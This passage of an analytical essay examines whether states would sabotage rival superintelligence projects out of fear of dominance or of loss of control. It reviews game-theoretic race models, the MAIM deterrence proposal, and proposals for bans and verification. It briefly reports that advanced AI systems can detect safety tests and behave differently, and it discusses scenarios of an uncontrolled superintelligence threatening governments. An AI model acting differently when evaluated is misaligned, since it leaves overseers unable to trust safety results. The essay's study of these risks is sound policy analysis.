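| Rival also fears dominance (W = 20) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Only an accident, but blocking is cheap (W = 0, C = 10) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Only an accident, but the builder expects to lose 20 by abstaining (W = 0) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.47 |

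If the rival fears only an accident, it has no reason to block the project until p passes 0.4. A builder with the same estimate would have given up at one third, leaving nothing to block. Adding a moderate fear of dominance lowers the rival's threshold to 0.25, so the two states clash over projects that the builder still considers worth the risk.

A rival that fears the builder's dominance enough will try to block even a project that is certain to stay under control. If W is 45, an even chance of preventing that loss is worth 22.5, and blocking costs only 20. In principle, a payment could dissuade this rival. If the builder promised to hand over 10 of its gain, the rival's loss would fall to 35 and blocking would no longer be worth the cost. The builder would keep 40, which is better than an even chance of 50. But the commitment problem arises again, because the builder would have to pay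 after it had become dominant, when nobody could force it to.

Fear of an accident alone can still lead to blocking if the two governments disagree about the danger. Let W be zero again and blocking cost 20, but suppose the builder puts p at 0.1 and the rival puts it at 0.5. The builder expects a net gain of 35 and goes ahead. The rival expects blocking to prevent an average loss of 25, so it tries to block. Such disagreements are likely. The builder knows more about its own safeguards, but it would call them adequate whether or not they were, so the rival has reason to discount what it hears. A state that thinks the danger is low is also more likely to be building in the first place.

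The same effect occurs without any disagreement when the rival loses little by trying to block the project. If an attempt lowers the rival's payoff by 10, the rival acts once p exceeds 0.2, while the builder continues until p reaches one third. The builder tolerates more risk because it counts only its own losses. Anyone who counted both countries' losses would stop the project at 0.2.

If one state is building an AI that nobody else would build, fear of an accident is enough to make a rival block it when the two states disagree about how dangerous the AI is, or when the rival would lose little by blocking compared with the harm an accident would do. Export controls are more likely than missile strikes to meet that second condition. Disagreement about the danger could justify even measures that would do the rival serious harm, if the rival were frightened enough.

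In some of these cases the rival could do better by paying the builder to stop. At p = 0.3, the builder expects to gain only 5 from its project, while a rival that fears only an accident expects to lose 30. A payment of 10 would leave both better off. This deal is easier to enforce than a promise to share the gains from victory, because the rival can pay in installments and stop if the work resumes. The rival would still need some way to detect a secret project.

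### If someone else will build it anyway

The model's result changes considerably if the builder does not believe that abstaining would keep the world safe. In the table's last row, the builder expects to lose 20 by abstaining because its rival would build instead, so it is willing to run risks of up to about 0.47. The loss of 20 could represent fear of a rival's victory that would leave the builder 20 worse off, or fear of a one-in-five chance that the rival loses control.

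Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning to the extreme case where the rival will certainly build if the builder does not, and the rival's project is just as likely to go out of control. The builder then faces the same expected loss, pL, whether or not it builds. The loss cancels out of the decision, so the builder goes ahead at any level of danger short of certain disaster. Tan derives this result from a more elaborate game in which two players choose when to deploy. The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the conditions under which they deploy despite expecting to lose by it, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan concludes that even serious AI disasters would not slow the race unless they eliminated the prize for winning.

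If Tan is right, it is little comfort that an accident would also hurt the builder. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. If one side's restraint gave the other time to work more carefully, or persuaded it to pause as well, the expected losses would no longer cancel out.

They also don't cancel when a state compares racing with blocking, because racing affects whose superintelligence arrives first, while a successful block can prevent anyone's from arriving. With the numbers above and W = 20, if a state that joins the race has an even chance of winning, racing is better than blocking when p is below 0.6 and worse when p is higher. This assumes that the state gives up its own project after stopping the other one. A government that expected disaster and was prepared to give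 up its own project would therefore have grounds to prefer blocking, as premise 4 requires. A government that thought the danger was moderate would probably race.

A state may also choose attack over defense, Powell argues, if guarding against a threat forever would be a greater burden than one attempt to eliminate it. A country that had to protect its banks and power grid from foreign AI indefinitely might reason this way whether it feared a rival's accident or a rival's victory.

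### Formal models of the race

Game theorists have studied AI races since *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest-scoring team builds the AI. The more precautions the winner has taken, the less likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from zero, where a team does not mind if another team succeeds, to one, where a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

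Enmity therefore corresponds to fear of dominance, and the race depends on it. Without enmity, every team takes full precautions. If two teams are at maximum enmity, their skill varies over the same range as their precautions, and neither knows its own skill or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving their enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams at maximum enmity under the same conditions, the chance is 80 percent.

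In this example, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if both teams learn each other's skill, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This gives reason to doubt that openness will prevent conflict. So does Powell's account of the 1930s, in which Britain's uncertainty about Hitler's aims helped keep the peace for a time, and Britain went to war after becoming more confident that it could not satisfy him. Sharing evidence should help two governments that disagree about the risk of an accident, but it may make matters worse if they learn that one of them is about to win.

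RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between normal development and faster, riskier development. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner benefits more, but the loser also gains by adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, both face the added danger.

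The result depends on whether that cost is larger than the advantage of accelerating alone. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Accelerating alone is then worth 20, a quarter of the difference between the prizes. If the shared cost is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 20, they are in a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, but each will follow if the other does, since both will already bear the cost. Tan describes the same cancellation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race a trust dilemma.

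Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. The countries can then keep cooperating even if winning would bring a large benefit, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that careful development leaves them better off in the meantime. A country that detects cheating can also punish it by accelerating permanently.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is closer to the question of blocking because it models sabotage as a choice for the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but in the one-shot game each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry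 worse. Conditions in which the two might cooperate on nonproliferation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers to humanity, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

In the RAND papers, a large shared danger can make cooperation possible. Repeated interaction can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it adds to instability in Root's. So the prospect of the United States and China dealing with each other for years is not in itself a reason to expect restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' model, at least, much depends on what each side gains along the way.

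The shared danger in both RAND papers is broader than accidents. Abraham and colleagues include misuse and conflict between great powers as well as uncontrolled AI, and Root includes a similar mix. A finding that greater danger encourages cooperation therefore cannot show how governments would respond to loss of control in particular.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two fears more clearly. Its model has one variable for the winner's advantage and another for the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, which can exceed the value of winning. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause out of self-interest if the harm is great enough, and both race if it is small. In between, under some conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Under other conditions, the leader pauses out of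 caution while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

A cautious leader would then have a strong safety motive for blocking, since it has given up its own project but still faces the danger from its rival's. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, states can only race or pause. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* and the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model cannot interfere with each other either. These three models can show why a reckless competitor would alarm a government, but not whether the government would respond with force. They also leave out the kind of alternative that Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where states combine restraint with reassurance and greater resilience.

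Most of the models also assume that the competitors agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and note that governments may interpret the same evidence differently. The assumption is a serious limitation when studying fear of a rival's accident, because disagreement about the danger is one of the main ways that fear could lead a state to block its rival.

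All of these models, including Root's, also leave out countries that are not in the race. Most governments have little prospect of building superintelligence first, but an uncontrolled one would endanger them as much as it would the countries competing to build it. Their fear of an accident is the least mixed with any hope of winning, but they usually have the least power to prevent one. In the worked illustration, a country whose attempts at blocking succeed only one time in ten would prevent an expected loss of at most 10, while the attempt itself would cause it a loss of 20. It would not try alone, however dangerous it thought the project was. It would have to find allies or persuade a stronger state to act.

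## The case that states will sabotage rival AI projects

The best-known forecast that states will block rivals' AI development is about states strong enough to act alone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

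### The reasoning behind MAIM

The forecast has six steps:

1. One state's lead in AI could grow into a monopoly on superintelligence, most plausibly through an intelligence recursion.
2. If that state kept control, it could dominate every other country. If it lost control, every country would be in danger.
3. Rival governments would see this coming, because their intelligence agencies watch foreign AI projects.
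4. They would not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
5. They would therefore damage the project, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keeping military strikes as a last resort.
6. Every government would expect this treatment, so none would make a bid for superintelligence.

Steps 1 to 5 predict sabotage. Step 6, which is easier to doubt, predicts that governments will rarely have to carry it out. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whose March 2025 commentary Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that giving up an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival wreck it, so a government facing that choice may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still influence how the rival builds. The rival would have to spend on defenses, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke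 an attack. Even if the RAND critics are right, the forecast of sabotage is no weaker, because governments may have to carry out threats that fail to deter.

Most of the reasoning is about dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage as the answer to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and predicts that governments will act before a rival can use a superintelligence as a weapon against them. Step 4 is about the builder's intentions, which matter only while the builder is in control. Loss of control is half of the dilemma in step 2, and it also affects the choice of what to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would clearly be warranted against a recursion, which raises fears of both dominance and loss of control.

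The forecast would still predict sabotage if it left out the risk of losing control of AI. It depends more on the danger that a rival will become dominant, which underlies its arguments that new weapons could defeat a nuclear power, that a rival's promises can't be trusted, and that a bid for superintelligence can count as an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja do rely mainly on the risk of accidents when they argue that even the builder's allies would have reason to fear a recursion. But this doesn't show that the allies would resort to sabotage, because they might not notice the danger or act on it. A country that relies on the United States for its defense would probably complain in private long before it considered damaging an American data center.

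### The forecast at its strongest

The forecast is most convincing when it requires little foresight from governments. Spies and military cyber units routinely target rivals' technology, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, so a government could have a plan ready before its leaders had thought much about superintelligence. Leaders would need convincing only once a recursion seemed to be under way, and they would have time if it took months or years.

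The data centers and supply chains are fragile for now, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting them all would slow the builder down. An attacker could begin with a small, deniable attack, see how the builder responded, and go further only if necessary.

Retaliation in kind might not deter an attacker that was losing the race, Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A trailing state might accept damage to its own AI program in exchange for greater damage to its rival's. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects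 or stealing their best models.

### Trailing powers and bystanders

The advocacy group ControlAI expects an outcome worse than a stable standoff. In its model, which assumes no international coordination, the superpowers race to superintelligence with heavy state support, and the race ends with a winner that nobody can resist, a loss of control, or a major war. War is likely if the states that are behind can see or predict the leader's progress, because they will eventually realize that waiting can only worsen their position. If they can't, the race continues until somebody wins or loses control.

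Hendrycks and Khoja want states to be able to see each other's AI projects because they expect this to calm governments, whereas in ControlAI's model it can trigger an attack. The accounts differ because Hendrycks and Khoja combine openness with inspections and talks about limits, which give a worried government an alternative to attacking, while ControlAI's model includes none.

The model depends on the strong assumption that access to AI decides almost everything else in world politics. ControlAI applies this assumption mainly to a future in which AI automates AI research, and finds outcomes much harder to predict if progress stalls before then.

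In the model, middle powers have little chance of winning the race and can't make a superpower stop by themselves. One remaining option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which ControlAI calls the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. If this is right, the allies that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would be frightened but could do little.

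Barnett and Scher describe a similar future, "Threat of Sabotage", as one path AI development might take. States might sabotage rivals' projects out of concern for the balance of power or fear of misaligned AI. Such an arrangement would be stable only if states could see and damage one another's projects, so Barnett and Scher ask how long a country would need to build a secret data center. They also raise the possibility that very tight security at AI companies could do harm by hiding progress from foreign governments that would otherwise be reassured.

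### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney's estimate of roughly 25 percent for MAIM is the product of three probabilities: that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it (0.7), that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months (0.6), and that the United States would then back down (0.6). By disempowerment, Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.

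Delaney defines each number as the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises aren't "largely independent", as Delaney calls them. But the numbers are hard to estimate separately because governments look ahead. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, as Delaney notes, so estimating the second number already requires a guess about the third. And if American leaders expected China to attack and themselves to give in, they might never race openly. The calculation also leaves out cases where threats cause a slowdown without an attack, because the second premise counts only actual attacks, even though Delaney's conclusion covers those cases.

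The 25 percent is better read as the chance that attacks cause a serious delay and the United States then gives way. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics delay AI by at least six months, but the second premise already includes such a delay. By Delaney's definitions, the chance of that delay is therefore 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States backs down. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

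Misaligned AI plays a small part in Delaney's argument. It is one of four reasons given for the first premise, which concerns a dominant United States that has superintelligence while no other country has anything comparable, though an American accident would endanger China even if Chinese AI were just as good. Delaney's main reason for expecting an attack is that China would not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty. Safety comes up again in the discussion of the third premise, where Delaney suggests that Washington could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, to avoid appearing to give in to China.

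### Whether rivals could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that governments could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Counting chips and data centers can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because an agency that can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it.

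These difficulties could lead to false alarms or missed threats. Arnold imagines US officials ordering sabotage because China is stockpiling advanced chips, when the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. Officials might also miss a new design that gives China superintelligence first. A government that suspects a breakthrough has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once, and it knows that its rival faces the same choice.

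Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this objection but blame the problem on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They think poor visibility would probably push states toward early or mistaken attacks with or without a theory of deterrence. This defends their proposals, but it also means the objection does little to weaken the forecast that states will sabotage rival projects, since governments that can't tell what their rivals are building may sabotage more projects, including harmless ones.

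The difficulty of judging a foreign project's risk weakens the idea that fear of an accident will lead states to sabotage it. To judge whether a project is about to escape control, spies would need to know what goals its AI has, and the developers may not know this themselves. Rendall and colleagues explain that a central method of training AI rewards a system for its behavior, while the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown. Advanced systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so an intelligence agency that stole all of a company's safety test results might still not know whether the company would keep control of its AI.

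### Where to draw the line

Deterrence works better when each side knows what will provoke the other. Delaney notes that a nuclear attack is a definite event, whereas an intelligence recursion could develop gradually. A company might let AI systems write some of its code, then design some of its experiments, then run most of its research, without any single step being big enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably already an early stage of this process.

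The usual reply is that a vague threat can still deter. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American generals who have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Governments could also clarify their limits over time, through talks or through small acts of sabotage that served as warnings.

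However, the start of a recursion might be harder to recognize than a blackout across half of the United States. Even people inside the laboratory might disagree about whether it had begun, so a builder could cross the line in good faith and see the resulting sabotage as unprovoked aggression. And if a recursion took only days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, even a clear line there would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could then agree on an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. That would make it easier to act in time, but states would also have to attack projects that were less obviously dangerous.

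### The risk of war

Past attacks on nuclear programs targeted countries that did not yet have the bomb. China and the United States both have it, and either might respond with force to a strike on its AI industry. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look more aggressive than the attacker intended. There are also strong norms against bombing another great power's civilian industry in peacetime, although data centers have been attacked in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

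Rendall and colleagues think a state might attack a nuclear-armed rival that is close to a decisive advantage. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Most defenders of the forecast expect something milder. A government would probably start with cyberattacks or deniable sabotage, which carry less risk of war. Mueller explains that such attacks are hard to prevent because a state that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and even a tiny chance of success may make an attack worth trying if it requires almost no resources. But an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. The forecast is therefore most likely to be right about the attacks with the least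 effect, and a string of minor cyberattacks would not meet Delaney's test of a six-month delay.

The milder methods may also stop working. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible and that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks. Governments would then have only the threat of missiles, which the two philosophers consider dangerously unstable.

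### Copying and stealing

A state that is behind may have better options than sabotage. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to use the technology more effectively. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive, while spying on them would be a priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively use an AGI built by a private American laboratory. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones so close together that none would have time to exploit its lead.

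Delaney sees the option of stealing models as a reason to doubt that China would attack, but notes that a stolen model might not be enough. China has fewer advanced chips, so it could have the same software as the United States and still fall behind. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research themselves, could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. Copying is therefore attractive only while the country that is behind can still catch up.

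Stealing a rival's AI system doesn't prevent an accident, and if its builders can't control it, the theft creates a second place where a disaster could begin. If Chinese intelligence tried hard to copy the most dangerous American models, this would suggest the Chinese government either expected to manage them more safely or wasn't very worried about losing control.

### What nuclear weapons still prevent

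Fearon, who published an account of why states fight in 1995, argues in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues that no lead in AI is likely to let one nuclear power conquer or dictate to another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. The United States has also been unable to make North Korea give up those weapons, despite its superiority. An AI that multiplied American wealth would not change this, because a country with a secure nuclear force can destroy cities without first winning on the battlefield.

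To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both would be very hard even with superintelligence. A disarming attack would involve thousands of steps, many dependent on physical equipment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, isolate its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and Fearon worries that the resulting arms race would be dangerous in itself, but he doubts that leaders would calmly choose to risk a first strike.

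Others expect far more from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge the question at all, any more than gorillas could work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would be pointless. People could not trust even their own government with such power, and the rational response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.

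Fearon offers this as a reason not to assume unlimited powers, but it also describes what would follow from that assumption. His main argument weakens only the fear of dominance. One of the five security problems he says AGI might cause is the emergence of artificial entities that threaten global security on their own, and he says he has no considered view on that problem. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a government and its people, so it would protect China against a United States that had superintelligence, but not against a superintelligence that had escaped from the United States.

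If Fearon is right, fear of an accident would account for a larger share of any remaining alarm. That does not make sabotage more likely overall, because the weapons that make a rival's victory less frightening also make it dangerous to attack its data centers.

### What leaders believe

Governments that don't believe in superintelligence will not sabotage foreign AI to prevent it. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might catch China unprepared. According to Rendall and colleagues, disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it can also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control.

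Hendrycks and Khoja reply that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Some opinions have changed since they wrote. Qing Yuan's warning in Qiushi in November 2026 indicates that at least some people in official Chinese circles take an intelligence explosion seriously.

The most systematic study of how such beliefs might lead to attacks is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set aside the question of whether AGI is technically feasible and asked what its development would do to relations between states. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the framework that they developed at RAND:

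- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- how much an attack would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including unacceptable demands once the rival is stronger

A state is most likely to attack a rival's AI project if its leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

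Burdette and Demelash's framework applies best to states that fear a rival's dominance. A government that expects a rival to lose control of its AI would still have to consider whether an attack would work and what the consequences would be. But it could have a reason to attack even if it expected neither a shift in power toward the rival nor a conflict with it. The study concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, which is little evidence of how governments would react to a foreign project they considered unsafe.

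Burdette and Demelash also disagree with MAIM's advocates about what to do. They would disperse and strengthen data centers so that no single strike could stop a country's progress, making attacks less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against strengthening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to succeed should even prefer less than the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals are less likely to bomb a project that they can quietly observe and disrupt.

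Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how near it is or what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't cancel a nuclear deterrent, a government might still attack if it feared that AI could. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. This is difficult in the United States, where AI companies influence such beliefs more than the government does and attract investment by promising revolutionary results.

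Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become helps officials prepare for it, but also gives them a motive to attack whoever is building it. Warnings about accidents pose less of a dilemma because they make the race look less worth winning. But officials who are told that AI may become too powerful to control might remember only that it may become very powerful.

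## The case that shared danger leads to restraint and joint enforcement

A government that took warnings about AI accidents seriously could stop projects on its own territory more easily than it could sabotage foreign ones, because it can license, inspect and close domestic companies without risking a war. On this view, fear of an accident leads a government to restrain its own projects before it tries to block a rival's, and rivals who share the fear may end up enforcing a ban together.

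### Stopping one's own companies first

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defense secretary Des Browne recommends that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. He argues that an AI nobody controls would strip every state of its sovereignty, a reason any government could accept. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It is less clear whether the United States and China would adopt bans of their own.

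In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues that states would choose restraint once they understood their own interests. He criticizes the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies races ahead in AI and denies its adversaries chips. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, because both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so a government that allowed a company to build it would risk its own overthrow.

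Tegmark proposes that each country adopt national safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could develop "tool AI", which people can control and use to accomplish specific goals, at full speed. They could not proceed with AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. Regulators already ask for this kind of evidence for nuclear reactors, for which Tegmark puts the acceptable risk of a meltdown at less than 0.0001 percent a year. The standards would cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its sale. This stage needs no treaty, because the United States and China would each adopt standards to protect themselves.

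Once both powers have standards, Tegmark expects them to harmonize the rules and begin "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit", so that AI companies can't escape the rules by moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments. This forecast also ends in blocking, but the two rivals act together against third countries.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness. American drug standards protect Americans even if China approves a dangerous medicine, because Americans need not take it. An American ban on AGI would protect them only from American accidents. If AGI meant certain loss of control, building it first would be just as fatal as letting China build it. But a government that put the risk at 10 percent might rather run that risk itself than leave the project to its rival. Tegmark's argument works only if leaders think disaster is very likely, or trust the other side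 to stop too. Regulators have also tended to act after people died. Congress required safety testing of new drugs in 1938, after a single medicine had killed about a hundred Americans.

### Banning superintelligence or banning data centers

ControlAI tries to reduce what a country would lose by restricting AI before others do. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its "precursors", which include chips, data centers, training techniques and today's AI systems. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that could stage a coup threatens the government that hosts it. But precursors are useful in war, science and business, so a country that gave them up alone would be disarming.

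Leahy and Alfour argue that a purely American ban on new data centers would also fail to prevent superintelligence, because companies could build abroad or get more out of existing ones. For example, training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000 originally and now costs about $73.

They would therefore limit precursors only through agreements that take effect once a critical mass of countries has joined. Countries that built data centers above a certain size might face export controls. Those that automated too much of their economy, or put general-purpose AI in charge of military command, might face sanctions or embargoes. Other countries would have a right of self-defense against any country that pursued superintelligence itself.

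The distinction explains how a government could act alone without falling behind, but it does less to reassure rivals. A country could assemble everything needed for superintelligence and stop before the last step, but nobody knows where that step begins. Its rivals would see its data centers growing and would have to trust a domestic law about how companies used them. Some of the penalized conduct also frightens rivals for other reasons. A highly automated economy, for example, may be a step toward losing control of AI, but it also gives a country power.

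### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark assumes that AGI would be uncontrollable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take no position on how likely that is. They start from the belief among advocates of racing that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and examine what else that would imply.

A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the builder. A decisive advantage probably requires a very fast leap in AI, since other states could catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. Such a leap makes losing control more likely because it leaves little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones fail, and racing draws money and people away from that work. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their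 own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to defend. A rival that saw the project coming might also go to war to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument need not apply to people who expect AI to bring only gradual advantages, but those people also have less reason to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most US politicians wanted something different, a general technological lead over China. Their argument does not show that pursuing such a lead is self-defeating.

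For those who do accept the assumption, the paper describes the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would remove the dilemma described in the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

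In another example from the same paper, restraint requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. If it put its own chance of losing control at 50 percent, it would only need to be just over 50 percent sure.

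Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification and would need little enforcement, since informed states would break it only if they suspected each other of doing so. That follows from only the first of the two examples. They would reply that war and the loss of democracy add to the danger of building, which lowers the trust required. The conclusion still depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

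### Whether two governments would agree about the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect states to agree to a ban once their leaders understand the danger. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no informed leader would rush to build a machine that would kill their own children. They concede that a reckless state might try if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction, but they think these odds are badly wrong.

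Governments could go on believing such odds for a long time, however, because no safe experiment would settle the matter. Specialists disagree too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. It argues that even this should be enough to make governments act, since regulators guard against much smaller risks from nuclear power. But 10 percent is the risk that the United States accepts in Katzke and Futerman's second example. A government that holds back on AI may fear that a rival will gain control of the world, which nuclear regulators do not usually have to consider when they refuse a license.

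A companion essay, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), expects less agreement. It considers plausible a world where one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other is unsure enough to hesitate. Some other governments and companies still oppose a halt, and some are too attracted by the potential rewards to be deterred. The worried countries would have to defeat those holdouts' projects. The essay models their coalition on wartime alliances between former enemies, such as that of the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany.

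That alliance shows that a shared threat can overcome deep hostility. But the Soviet Union, which had signed a pact with Germany in 1939, joined only after Germany invaded it in 1941. A superintelligence might not leave its victims time to form a coalition after the first attack.

### Whether inspectors could verify restraint

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because trying to build superintelligence with current technology would require enormous data centers that satellites can see. They also think such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that a country could give it up without disrupting its economy. They take these last two criteria from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best for technologies that meet both.

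In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognizable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. This would do little to prevent accidents, since an uncontrollable system might come from a civilian laboratory. A bid for superintelligence may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary AI development. Leahy and Alfour point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta openly say they are building superintelligence, but all three also sell or give away ordinary AI products.

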